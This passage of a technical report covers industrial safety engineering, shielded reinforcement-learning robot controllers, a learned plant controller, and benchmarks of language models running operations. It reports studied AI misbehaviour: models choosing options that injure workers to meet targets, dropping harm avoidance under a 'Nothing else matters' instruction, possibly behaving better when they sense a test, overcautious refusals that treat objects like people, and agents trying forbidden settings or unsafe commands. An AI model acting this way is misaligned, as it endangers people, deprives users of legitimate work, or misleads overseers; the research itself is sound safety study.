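The 18,000-year figure is not credible because the formula assumes that an alarm reveals a disagreeing sensor at once and that a technician fixes it quickly. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* states this assumption explicitly. If failed sensors stayed in place until the annual test, the rate would be $3\lambda_S^2 T$, or one trip in 33 years.

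### Common-cause failure

A larger error is the assumption that the sensors fail independently. The same technician may miscalibrate all three on the same afternoon, or the same frost may block the pipes that connect them to the reactor. Engineers usually allow for this with a beta factor, $\beta$, the fraction of failures that strike every sensor at once. Ye's formula for a miss with two-out-of-three voting then becomes

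$$\big((1-\beta)\lambda_D T\big)^2 + \frac{\beta\lambda_D T}{2}$$

The second term has the form of the single-sensor formula, because for shared failures the three sensors behave like one. With $\beta$ at 10 per cent, an assumed figure, the results are:

| Voting | Chance of missing a demand | Needless trips a year | One needless trip in |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 years |
| One out of two | 0.0011 | 0.2 | 5 years |
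| Two out of three | 0.0013 | 0.010 | 100 years |

Needless trips with two-out-of-three voting are now about 180 times as frequent, and the chance of a miss with one-out-of-two voting is eight times as high. Both arrangements drop from the integrity level 3 range to the level 2 range. The full function also includes a logic unit and valves, whose chances of failure add to these. Shared failures very slightly reduce needless trips with one-out-of-two voting, to 0.19 a year, because two sensors failing together cause one trip instead of two. Lundteigen and Rausand include this correction in one of the methods they compare in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, while Ye leaves it out.

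Common-cause failures have the same effect on a machine. A sensor with 0.02 dangerous failures a year has a rate of 2.3 per million hours, which is in the range for performance level c. By this calculation, two such sensors, tested annually, would reach level e if they failed independently, but they reach only level d if $\beta$ is 10 per cent.

So a designer gains more from lowering $\beta$, for example by using sensors of different types, than from adding a fourth sensor. But $\beta$ is hard to measure. According to *Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems*, which collected failures from Norwegian oil and gas plants, few people outside the nuclear industry had studied field experience systematically. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, later derived beta factors and checklists for particular types of equipment from operating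 experience.

The calculated chance of a miss depends on the model of shared failures as well as the value of $\beta$. A plain beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables all the sensors, but two-out-of-three voting fails when only two are stuck. SINTEF's *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* describes the Norwegian PDS method, which accounts for this by multiplying $\beta$ by a factor that depends on the voting. Lundteigen and Rausand give this factor as 2.0 for two-out-of-three voting. That raises the chance of a miss from 0.0013 to about 0.0023, so the reactor's sensors no longer meet the 0.002 limit for people, although they still would with one-out-of-two voting.

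For needless trips, $\beta$ is even less certain. Lundteigen and Rausand warn that the usual checklist concerns dangerous failures, and that safe failures can have different causes. A jammed actuator can stop a valve from closing, but it can't make the valve close early. Some needless trips don't involve a failure. Reflected sunlight may set off a flame detector, or the detector may respond correctly to a welder's torch. Voting won't prevent the trip if three detectors point at the same welder.

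### What needless trips cost, and what restarts risk

IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a maximum rate of needless trips, but Ye notes that the standard gives no formula for calculating the rate and that safety engineers often overlook it. If a design meets its safety target, companies can make the remaining choices on financial grounds. Cenosco's *SIS Spurious Trip Calculator*, a software manual, recommends extra sensors if they earn a return of at least 15 per cent, but still requires the new design to meet the target for missed demands. A controller with prioritised constraints likewise puts safety requirements before financial ones.

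Moving from one-out-of-two to two-out-of-three saves roughly $4,200 a year if each stop costs about $22,000, the average in the simulated acetone plant. Under the 15 per cent rule, the third sensor is worth buying if it costs less than about $28,000.

Comparing the two voting arrangements also gives a break-even cost for a missed demand. With one real demand every ten years, moving from one-out-of-two to two-out-of-three voting causes one more miss in about 46,000 years, using the plain beta factor. The saving from fewer needless trips equals the added harm if a miss costs about $190 million. Going from one sensor to two adds a needless trip every ten years and is worthwhile if a miss costs more than about $2.5 million, excluding the price of the sensor. At the American value of $14.2 million per life, a one in six chance that a miss kills somebody would be enough to justify the second sensor.

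Needless trips can also hurt people, so this accounting is wrong to count only injuries for missed shutdowns and only money for needless ones. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, list lost production, stress on equipment, and hazards while the plant is being restored. Valves and pipes heat and cool, and operators carry out by hand steps they rarely practise. Ye adds that every restart is another opportunity for human error, and that frequent trips can lead operators to bypass the shutdown. Sometimes the needless action is itself dangerous, as when an airbag inflates on an open road.

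For the reactor, two-out-of-three voting avoids 0.19 restarts a year but adds 0.00002 missed demands. If more than about 1 restart in 8,800 causes an accident as bad as a missed demand, two-out-of-three voting is safer for people as well as cheaper. Few plants could show that their restarts cause such accidents less often. IEC 61508 nonetheless classes the failures that cause needless trips as safe, whereas OREDA, a reliability database for offshore equipment, classes them as critical because they interrupt production.

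### Why a learned component is hard to credit

A camera and a neural network that detects people could replace the scanner around the robot arm. To count the protection this system provides in these calculations, an engineer needs its dangerous failure rate, but the usual ways of estimating that rate don't work well.

O'Brien (2025), in *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, explains that assessors rate hardware with numbers and software by how its developers built and checked it. Hardware wears out at rates that can be estimated from field records. Ordinary software doesn't wear out, so assessors check whether each requirement traces to specific code and whether tests have exercised every branch. A neural network has no line of code for "stop when a worker is crouching", because the behaviour is spread over millions of learned numbers. O'Brien lists requirement tracing, code coverage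 and unit testing among the checks that do not directly apply to neural networks.

Engineers can instead measure how often the network misses people. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 independent tests without a miss. That is feasible, but the result only holds for people and scenes like those in the test. O'Brien gives the failure rate in a place $O$ as

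$$\lambda_O = \sum_x \lambda(x)\,p_O(x)$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is the failure rate in situation $x$ and $p_O(x)$ is how often that situation occurs there. Suppose the network misses 1 in 1,000 people who are standing and everyone who is crouching behind a pallet. If 1 per cent of the people who enter the cell are crouching, it misses 1.1 per cent of them overall. If the factory moves a parts rack and the share rises to 10 per cent, it misses about 10 per cent, although nobody has touched the software. An annual test of the camera would not reveal this.

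Adding a second network helps less than adding a second pressure sensor. If both networks were trained on the same pictures, both will probably miss the crouching worker. In the example, the second network would share over 90 per cent of the first's misses, so a beta factor of 10 per cent would be far too optimistic. One-out-of-two voting would reduce the overall miss rate only from 1.1 to 1.0 per cent.

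### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and the drafts that follow it

The ISO and IEC technical report TR 5469 (Indian edition) addresses these problems. It acknowledges that existing safety standards do not properly cover AI and that some forbid it. It offers a statistical confidence interval for a neural network's errors rather than a hard upper bound, and that interval depends on the test data being sufficiently similar to the data the network receives in use. When designers rely on redundant networks, the report suggests using different teams, training data, labelling rules and types of sensor, and running simulations to look for shared failures.

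The report sorts AI by how engineers use it and by how well they can verify it. For the arm, the usage levels would look roughly like this:

| Level | Use of the learned component |
|---|---|
| A1 | It decides whether to stop the arm |
| A2 | It checks the scanner for faults but cannot decide to stop the arm |
| B1, B2 | Engineers use it only while developing the safety function |
| C | It plans the arm's movements, which affects how often the scanner has to act |
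| D | Isolation prevents it from affecting the safety function |

Class I technology can satisfy existing standards, and class II can do so with additional methods. The report identifies no adequate methods for class III, so it provides a solution for that class only at level D. At every other level, learning has to end before the component goes into service.

Level C is easy to underestimate because a learned controller can change the frequency of demands without touching the shutdown. The frequency of accidents is the frequency of demands multiplied by the chance of missing one. If the controller is rewarded more for running the reactor close to the pressure limit, demands might rise from one in ten years to one a month, a 120-fold increase. At more than one demand a year, engineers also have to rate the shutdown by its dangerous failures per hour instead of using the calculation for rare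 demands.

TR 5469 also describes conventional supervisors that confine a learned component to a safe range or switch to a simpler back-up. If the supervisor's limits are crude, they can restrict the component so much that it only reproduces them, and there is no longer any benefit to using it.

The report contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them. ISO/IEC's register shows that in May 2024 ISO and IEC dropped an initial plan for a single document, and the project now has three parts. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, part 1 sets requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance, and part 3 gives examples.

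This work was still unfinished in mid-2026. Voting on the committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. Reynolds & Moore's 30 June webinar, *ISO/IEC TS 22440 Inside the Standard* (2026), was based on a draft whose content could change. O'Brien expects the next version of IEC 61508 to turn the material in TR 5469 into requirements. Carmakers already have a counterpart, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), but O'Brien says the industry has not agreed on how to show that a system satisfies it.

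In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Michael Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, expects that if an accident happened today, people would ask why the manufacturer took the risk of using AI. He adds that at some point they may instead ask why it did not use AI that would have prevented the accident. Some of his colleagues think that point will never come, and others think it has already passed for simpler sensors.

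## Trials of reinforcement-learning controllers near people and in plants

A learned controller can plan a machine's movements while a separate, conventional program checks them and stops the machine if necessary. Researchers have tested this arrangement around people mostly in simulation, because an untrained controller moves almost at random. Chemical companies have let learned controllers run parts of working plants, in one case for more than four years.

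### Checking each movement before the arm makes it

*Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024) presents eight simulated tasks in which a robot arm works with or near a person, and tests learned controllers on six of them. The person's movements come from recordings of real people doing the same job, with 8 to 15 recordings per task. If the robot is late for a handover, the recording pauses, and small random movements keep the simulated person from standing unnaturally still.

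The tasks come with a safety shield, a program that checks the arm's next movement and can replace it with a stop. It is the same kind of filter that Oh and colleagues would use to keep the probability of failure at exactly zero. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, describe how the shield works. The learned controller chooses a new target for the arm's joints five times a second. The shield runs 250 times a second, and every 4 milliseconds it does the following:

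1. It works out the next small step of the movement that the controller wants, followed by hard braking to a standstill.
2. It calculates the space that the arm would sweep through before coming to rest.
3. It calculates the space that any part of the person could reach in the same time, assuming that no joint of the body moves faster than 2 metres per second and adding a margin for measurement error.
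4. If the two spaces never overlap, the arm takes the step, and the new braking path becomes its back-up.
5. If they do overlap, the arm follows the braking path that passed the previous check.

The arm starts at rest, which the shield counts as safe. After that, the arm takes a step only if a checked braking path follows it. As long as the assumptions about the person are true, the arm can therefore always stop in time, whatever the learned controller chooses. Each check took an average of half a millisecond on a laptop.

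Because the shield checks so often, the arm can work closer to people. The simulated arm's joints need about 0.23 seconds to stop from top speed, and a hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 0.46 metres in that time. If the shield checked only once per decision, it would have to allow for another 0.2 seconds of movement, bringing the total distance the hand could cover to 0.85 metres.

### Collisions and success with and without the shield

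Thumm and Althoff trained the same learning algorithm with and without the shield. The simulated arm was fixed to a workbench, and a person walked up to the bench and used a wrench.

In one experiment, the arm had to reach randomly chosen positions. Without the shield, it hit the person in about 20 per cent of the 6,000 training runs, which would have meant about 1,200 collisions on a real workbench. With the shield, the moving arm never hit anyone. The unshielded arm learned slightly faster, but by the end both versions reached the target about 65 per cent of the time. The shielded arm ran out of time in about 25 per cent of runs, mostly because the person was blocking the way. In the other 10 per cent, the person walked into the arm after it had stopped.

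In the other experiment, the person stood in the arm's shortest path. The unshielded arm hit them in almost every run during the first half of training, and in about a quarter of runs later. It never learned to reach the target. The shielded arm learned to go around the person, probably because its runs did not end in early collisions.

The reward function in these experiments would fail the test that Knox and colleagues applied to self-driving cars. The arm loses 1 point at each step until it reaches the target, and a collision ends the run with no extra penalty. An arm that hits someone on its first step therefore loses 1 point, while one that waits through all 100 steps loses 100. Thumm and Althoff also tried a large collision penalty on the unshielded arm, but training still failed. The shield prevented every dangerous collision even though the reward function was a poor guide to safety.

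*Human-Robot Gym* has no such comparison, because the shield was active in all its experiments. It does show which tasks a learned controller can manage with a shield in place:

| Task | Contact with the person | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | Not allowed | Solved |
| Pick up an object and place it | Not allowed | Solved, with nearly 100% success |
| Lift an object together | Not allowed | Partly solved |
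| Hand an object to the person | Allowed at very low speed | Partly solved |
| Take an object from the person | Allowed at very low speed | Not solved |
| Stack objects together | Not allowed | Not solved |

Thumm and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to difficult handling and complicated human movement. The best controller for picking and placing earned extra reward for acting like a hand-written expert program, and it outperformed that program. On the lifting task, controllers trained on seven recordings of human movement did only slightly worse on two that were not used in training. The shield does not need such a test because it accounts for any human movement below the speed limit it assumes, whether or not the movement resembles a recording.

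### Reducing unnecessary braking

A shield that brakes whenever a collision is possible will often brake when no collision was coming. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often such a shield intervened while an arm reached for targets near a simulated person. After training, the shield intervened in 2.5 per cent of steps. At five decisions a second, that is an average of once every 8 seconds, which would make the arm's movement jerky and rather slow.

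One remedy is to subtract reward for each intervention. In a simulated navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect, while a penalty of 0.1 made the robot prioritize avoiding the shield above all else and become much worse at its task. The researchers also tried a constrained decision process that limited the number of interventions. On the arm task, this failed even after exhaustive tuning.

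Checking each decision as a whole before the arm began to carry it out worked better. If the movement might trigger the shield, the program either tried random alternatives until one passed or moved the target to a nearby point clear of the person. On the arm task, both methods cut interventions to about 0.25 per cent of steps with little or no loss of performance. In the navigation tasks, the random alternatives helped less because the program often failed to find a safe one.

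The shield keeps running in all these versions, so a badly chosen penalty wastes time but does not expose anyone to a moving arm. Penalties are therefore much easier to experiment with than when they are the only protection. The team also ran the controllers on a real six-jointed arm near a person and reports smoother movement and fewer interventions with the new methods, but the evidence is a video demonstration without collision counts.

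### What the guarantee assumes about people

The limit of 2 metres per second comes from ISO 13855, the standard on how fast people approach machines. Someone who stumbles and throws out a hand may exceed it. At 3 metres per second, the hand would travel 0.69 metres in the time for which the shield allows 0.46 metres, so it could reach the robot arm before the robot stops.

The shield also needs the position of every part of the person's body, to within a known error. Thumm and Althoff suggest using a motion-capture system. A simulation supplies these positions directly, but a real cell has pallets and pillars that hide people. Even in the simulated navigation tasks, one obstacle could hide another from the robot's laser scanner. Thumm and colleagues gave the shield the exact position of every obstacle, because allowing for hidden ones would have made it more restrictive. The guarantee therefore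 does not cover a worker whom the sensors miss.

Standing still must also be safe. In one navigation task, buttons could become forbidden at the moment the robot touched them. Stopping on a button therefore did not prevent a violation, so the team left the buttons out of the shield. A humanoid robot that falls over without power is a more serious example of the same problem.

For handovers, the shield allows contact but first slows the arm to 5 millimetres per second. By the earlier rough calculation, a 4 kg arm could move at 0.81 metres per second, about 160 times as fast, before reaching the pain limit at the chest. That margin is large for a hand that is free to move away, but a slow arm can still crush a trapped hand if nothing limits its force. The team plans to add a controller that yields under pressure.

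*Online Generation of Safely Executable Robot Trajectories Using Reinforcement Learning* (Kiemel, 2024) uses a similar check for stationary obstacles. A background simulation tests each risky action, and a braking movement replaces the action if necessary. This strictly prevents collisions with stationary obstacles when the arm is on a stable base. For moving obstacles, Kiemel instead trained a network to estimate the risk of each action. The network needs little computing time and reduced collisions, but its estimates depend on its training data and do not guarantee that the arm will avoid a collision.

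### Safety as part of the reward

Abbas and colleagues took the other approach and put penalties for collisions and high speed into the reward function. They compared the result with an ordinary reward function on a real arm, in about 20 tests per version and task:

| Result on the real arm | Ordinary reward | Reward with safety penalties |
|---|---|---|
| **Grasping a cube** | | |
| Successful grasps | 3 | 5 |
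| Successful grasps without a violation | 3 | 3 |
| Collisions per test | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Speed violations per test | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| **Grasping with a bar in the way** | | |
| Successful grasps | 0 | 3 |
| Successful grasps without a violation | 0 | 1 |
| Collisions with the bar per test | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Speed violations per test | 0.26 | 2.05 |

The penalties seem to have helped the arm avoid the bar, but speed violations became five to eight times as frequent, even though the new reward function penalised them. With so few tests, some of these differences may be due to chance.

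Abbas and colleagues nevertheless rate the controller at safety integrity level 2, with the agreement of a safety expert. They counted one violation per 742 steps on the real arm and used 1/742, or 0.0013, as the probability of failure on demand, although this figure measures how often the controller breaks a limit. If the arm took one step a second, it would break a limit about every 12 minutes. Performance level d, which is roughly comparable to integrity level 2, allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Abbas and colleagues treat the violations as harmless. That is reasonable in a cell with a cube and a metal bar, but it is little evidence that the violations would be harmless in a cell with a worker.

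The shield guarantees that the arm is at rest before a tracked person moving below the speed limit can touch it. A penalty only lowers the score for collisions, and the controller learns from whatever collisions occur in training. Nobody moved around in the training or the tests, so this reward function includes no assumption about human movement and gives no guarantee of safety around moving people. Separately from the reward, the control software ignored commands above the joint speed limits, and the test cell had safety sensors.

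### Four years of running a distillation column

A synthetic-rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, uses a learned controller on a distillation column that separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. JSR owned the plant when the project began, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the column's liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026). Conventional automatic control had not managed this, partly because rain and snow can suddenly change conditions in the column.

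The control-systems company Yokogawa developed the learning algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. According to Yokogawa (2022), the controller had to keep the liquid at an appropriate level, make products that met their specifications and use as much waste heat as possible. The announcement gives no formula or weights for these aims, but none of them concerns injury.

People were protected instead by fixed rules that limited what the controller could command, and by the plant's existing alarms, interlocks, emergency shutoff and fire protection, which all stayed active. The companies had also planned what to do if the controller malfunctioned, and operators could switch the controller off at any time and return to ordinary control. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) explains that the controller runs on a separate computer connected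 to the plant's main control system.

The companies also introduced it slowly. The algorithm learned on a simulator in only about 30 trials, according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*. Engineers then compared its choices with past operating data, including how it would have acted when problems occurred. If they could not easily explain its behaviour, they retrained it. For the next six months, it only made suggestions, and operators typed in the ones they accepted.

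The controller first ran the column by itself from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The run lasted 35 days, against the plant's minimum of 30, with no manual takeover and no product that failed its specification. Operators adjusting the valves every 15 minutes would have made about 3,400 adjustments in that period. After the controller had run for almost another year, Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant would officially adopt it. By 2026 the controller had run for more than four years, apart from regular shutdowns, and used about 40 per cent less steam than manual control.

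The operators were less relaxed than these figures suggest. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the controller. It was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They have since become comfortable with it, and some staff say they learn from watching it.

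The published accounts differ somewhat on how much maintenance the controller needs. Donepudi and colleagues, who work for Yokogawa and a subsidiary, report that it resumed after a routine shutdown without retraining, but Yokogawa's interview with the plant's staff describes a modified version that started in April 2022, after a shutdown for maintenance. Nearly all the information comes from Yokogawa, its customer or coverage that Yokogawa sponsored. The claims about production are probably sound, since the plant has kept using the controller, but neither company has much reason to publicise near misses.

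Yokogawa has since installed the same type of algorithm at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several learned controllers work together to run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. These gases typically include hydrogen sulphide, which is so poisonous that a leak could kill people nearby. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that Yokogawa again trained the controllers on a simulator, then connected them to the plant's control system so that its existing safety functions would apply. The controllers were introduced in three phases.

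Cook (2025) reports that by October 2025 the Fadhili plant was using 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5 per cent less power. These figures measure efficiency, and the companies announced them while a detailed evaluation was still under way.

### Do the plant trials show that the cost functions were safe?

The column's record is impressive evidence that a learned controller can do the job, but much weaker evidence about rare accidents. Even if nothing dangerous happened in the first 840 hours, the true rate of dangerous events could be as high as one in 280 hours, at 95 per cent confidence. Four years without a dangerous event, or about 35,000 hours, would only rule out rates above roughly one every 16 months, whereas the company in the earlier reactor example tolerated one death in 5,000 years.

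A longer record would not settle the question either, because it would describe the controller together with its interlocks, limits and operators. Yoshiro Sakura, the ENEOS Materials manager who presented the project in 2026, said that the AI model "was never the only safety barrier". Measuring what the cost function contributes by itself would require removing the other barriers. Thumm and Althoff did that in simulation, and the arm began hitting people, but no responsible company would try it on a column full of butadiene.

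This separation of roles is deliberate. In Japan, the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) covers seven AI projects in plants, including the one at Yokkaichi. Its diagrams for pipe inspection and catalyst monitoring show interlocks and alarms as systems independent of the AI. Bloor and colleagues describe a similar research design, in which a learned controller sets the most economical schedule and a predictive controller below it enforces the constraints. They note that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself guarantee stable control.

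In normal running, a cost function that targets output still tends to keep people safe, because a column with a steady level and good product is usually well away from dangerous conditions. The interlocks may hardly ever have had to act. But ranking injury above production matters only when the two conflict, for example if keeping the product within specification meant tolerating a rising pressure. At Yokkaichi, the interlocks and the operators would handle such a case, so the controller's cost function would not need to include that ranking.

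Plants could test this further, without removing any protection, by counting how often the alarms, limits and interlocks acted before and after the learned controller took over. If the interlocks acted more often afterwards, the controller might be saving steam by running closer to the limits, like the reactor controller in the previous section. Yokogawa's 2022 announcement covers quality, yield, energy, cost and human intervention, but does not include such a count. The robot researchers did publish one, which showed that their shield acted on 2.5 per cent of steps.

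## Tests of language models that run industrial operations

Unlike the companies at Yokkaichi, which could list the aims behind their controller's reward function, a factory that puts a language model in charge of equipment has no such list. The developer has trained the model on text and on feedback about its answers, and the factory gives it a goal in ordinary words, such as meeting a shipping target, but neither has written down a weight for injury. To find out how the model ranks people and property, researchers have to give it decisions in which the two conflict.

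### Paired scenarios that harm people or objects

*MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,440 written scenarios in which the model acts as a manager. Each scenario has a goal, a measure of success and two options. In one scenario, the model runs a farm. One option meets the production target but causes minor injuries to workers, while the other avoids the injuries but misses the target.

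In 1,428 of the scenarios, the more productive option harms people. In the other 1,012, it damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, and the benefit clearly exceeds the damage. A sensible manager would reject the more productive option in the first set and choose it in the second. The second set therefore identifies models that avoid harm only because they reject anything that sounds harmful.

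Three language models wrote the scenarios, which cover eleven sectors, including manufacturing and construction. The harm to people can be physical, economic, emotional or legal. Many details encourage the tested model to choose the harmful option: the harm is statistically small and hard to trace, competitors already accept it, and the model may be shut down if it misses its target.

Simhi and colleagues asked 25 people to judge a sample of the scenarios. On a scale where 1 means the productive option is much more harmful to people and 4 is neutral, scenarios with people at risk averaged 2.9 and those with objects at risk averaged 4.0. The main test uses only the kinds of scenario that participants rated clearly harmful, which averaged 2.14. Participants also found the scenarios fairly realistic, rating those with harm to people 4.0 out of 5 and those with harm to objects 3.4.

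These are the main results, in per cent:

| Model | Spared people | Accepted damage to objects | Combined score | Spared people when told that only the goal matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9 | 12.9 | 22.7 | 89.6 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87.5 | 44.1 | 58.6 | 76.4 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 88.7 | 41.5 | 56.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0 | 84.6 | 67.4 | 0.7 |
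| GPT-4o | 44.1 | 97.3 | 60.7 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.5 | 97.4 | 33.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.9 | 98.3 | 12.8 | 1.1 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, which is low if either of them is low. (The table leaves out a version of Gemini with limited reasoning, which often failed to answer in the required form.)

Claude Sonnet 4 looks the safest, but it hardly distinguished between harming people and damaging objects. It chose the productive option in at most 4.1 per cent of cases when that would harm people and in 12.9 per cent when it would damage only objects, a gap of about 9 percentage points. GPT-4o's gap was about 41 points, although it harmed people far more often. If these choices carried over to a factory, a robot arm controlled by Claude Sonnet 4 would stop nearly as often for a carton as for a person, which would give its operators a strong incentive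 to override it.

### What the choices imply about the price of injury

Simhi and colleagues conclude that the models recognise harm but rank it badly against their goals, and the models' own ratings support this. When asked to rate the options on the scale that the human judges had used, every model rated the productive option as harmful in the scenarios with people and as roughly neutral in the scenarios with objects. Qwen3-8B, which harmed people most often, gave the harmful options the most severe average rating, 1.07. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the mildest, 2.99. In some answers, the model acknowledged the harm but still chose the harmful option.

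The researchers also varied the size of the harm and the benefit. Every model became more careful when the harmful option affected 15 per cent of people instead of 5. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Qwen models were more willing to harm people when the operational benefit was 50 per cent instead of 10, as a controller with a finite penalty for injury would be. The benefit made little difference to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, whose choices were closer to a lexicographic ordering.

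However, the weight a language model appears to give to avoiding injury can change with one line of its instructions. The last column of the table shows the results after the researchers added "Make sure that you achieve your goal. Nothing else matters". With that line, Gemini 2.5 Pro spared people in fewer than 1 in 100 scenarios, down from more than half. Ordinary rewording of the scenarios made little difference.

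A plant manager thinking only of output might write an instruction like this one before a busy week, so the test is relevant even if the instruction tells the model to ignore harm and a model that complies is only doing as it was told. Like the engineer who raises the arm's stopping threshold to prevent needless stops, the manager would be giving injuries less weight without noticing.

Forcing the model to choose between two options makes the results easy to score, but it excludes actions a good manager would often take. The model cannot slow the machine down, ask a supervisor or suggest a third plan, and a refusal to choose counts as a wrong answer. Slowing down was often the cheapest action for the arm with the £2,000 part, but a test without that option cannot show whether a model would find it.

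As in the earlier example of managers comparing outcomes, a single choice gives only an upper or lower limit on the price of an injury. Narrowing the range would take a series of questions about different sums of money.

*HarvestBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring how much a model will give up to prevent harm, though only harm to animals. It gives a model a task in which avoiding an animal takes extra fuel, and records whether the model uses that fuel. Four of its models had also been tested on whether they raise a harm that nobody has mentioned. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the four on that test, but was the least likely to use extra fuel to avoid an animal. A model that raises harms unprompted may therefore still not give up anything to prevent them.

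Some ManagerBench answers included remarks about being tested. A model that behaves better when it detects signs of a test would look safer in these results than it is in use.

### Newer models and hazards that nobody points out

The models tested in ManagerBench date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models show some of the same weaknesses, but their scores are not directly comparable because they were tested on different tasks.

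*BARC-Bench* (2026) gives models 110 ordinary office requests that they can carry out safely or harmfully, with five attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra was the safest of the four configurations tested, yet it committed at least one violation on 27.3 per cent of the tasks. Its violation rate per attempt must therefore lie between 5.5 per cent, if it failed once on each of those tasks, and 27.3 per cent, if it failed every time. In many failures, the model had found the relevant restriction but did not use it properly. The office tasks carry no risk of physical injury, but plant procedures also contain restrictions that an operator has to find and apply.

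In ManagerBench, the description of each option includes the harm. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate software through its screens and must work out the hazard from what they see. Adding one sentence about the hazard to the user's instruction cut harmful actions to between 1.1 and 22 per cent for every general-purpose model. The screens had not changed, so the models evidently had enough information to recognise the danger but had not put it together. The sentence had little effect on two specialised computer-use agents, which still acted harmfully in 71.6 and 50.7 per cent of cases.

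In a plant, one screen may show that a crew is working on a pump while the button that starts the pump is on another screen.

The proprietary models in *SEAM* caused harm much less often, but for three of the five this was partly because they did less. They completed only 24.2 to 65.5 per cent of the harmless versions of the tasks, while other models completed more than 90 per cent. The overcaution that ManagerBench found in Claude Sonnet 4 evidently persists.

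### Unexpected events on a production line

Factories already have fixed logic for routine work, so the main reason to use a language model is to handle events nobody planned for. In *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents*, Xia, Jazdi and colleagues (2024) tested this on a small production line at the University of Stuttgart. Software turned sensor signals into short messages, such as a report that a carrier had reached a conveyor, and the model replied with a reason and a command.

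The team compared the commands with reference answers in 100 cases. The model's instructions covered 68 of them, and the other 32 were unexpected events. GPT-4o gave the right command in all the routine cases but in only 41 per cent of the unexpected ones. Llama-3-70B was right in 87 per cent of the routine cases and 50 per cent of the unexpected ones. A much smaller model, Qwen2-7B, had the highest score of these three on unexpected events, at 69 per cent, but got more than a third of the routine cases wrong.

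Any command that differs from the reference counts as wrong in this test, even a needless stop, so a wrong command is not necessarily dangerous. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) describes one that could be. When a conveyor failed to move forward, the model ran it backwards to clear a possible jam, but the correct response was to alert a supervisor. If a worker had already reached in to free the conveyor, the reversal could have caught their hand.

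After further training on the collected cases, GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on both kinds of event. The score is weak evidence of how it would handle new events, because the team apparently tested the models on the same cases it had used to train them. Xia recommends using such systems as assistants whose commands a person reviews, and notes that nobody has assessed them in unsupervised, safety-critical settings.

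Another way to handle alarms is to write the order of priorities into the procedure the model follows. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes an agent that responds to alarms at the loading dock of a fulfilment centre. Its procedure is a decision tree with 44 decision points and 19 possible actions. Before the agent shuts down a robot with a faulty suction cup, it must confirm that the shutdown is "safe" or unavoidable.

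"Safe" here means that the remaining equipment can handle the flow of packages. This condition makes sense for a worn suction cup. If someone reused it for a fault that could injure a worker, a model that followed the procedure perfectly would wrongly put throughput ahead of the worker's safety.

### Live commands to an air-handling plant

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language models change settings on a working plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant dries and cools air, like the equipment that supplies industrial dry rooms. In some runs the model had to raise the dew point of the air leaving a test chamber, and in others it had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C. Most runs used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and some used GPT-5.6 Sol.

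Every command went through a safety layer, a fixed program that checked the following in order:

1. Is this setting on the list for the current run?
2. Is the new value within the permitted range?
3. Has a person changed anything on the plant recently?
4. Does the change respect the limits on step size, total change and waiting time?

The models reached the target in 12 of 14 runs. The safety layer rejected 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen of the rejected commands named a setting that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one made too large a change in a single step.

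Many of the refusals were less alarming than they seem from the total alone. Joo and Kim told the models the goal but did not say which setting they could change or by how much, so the models had to learn this from the refusals. Eleven of the 15 wrong settings were the chilled-water temperature, which the plant's documentation advises adjusting together with the supply-air temperature. A human operator who had read the same documents might have tried it too. The refusals still confirm that a model will try any setting it predicts will help, so something other than the model has to enforce the limits.

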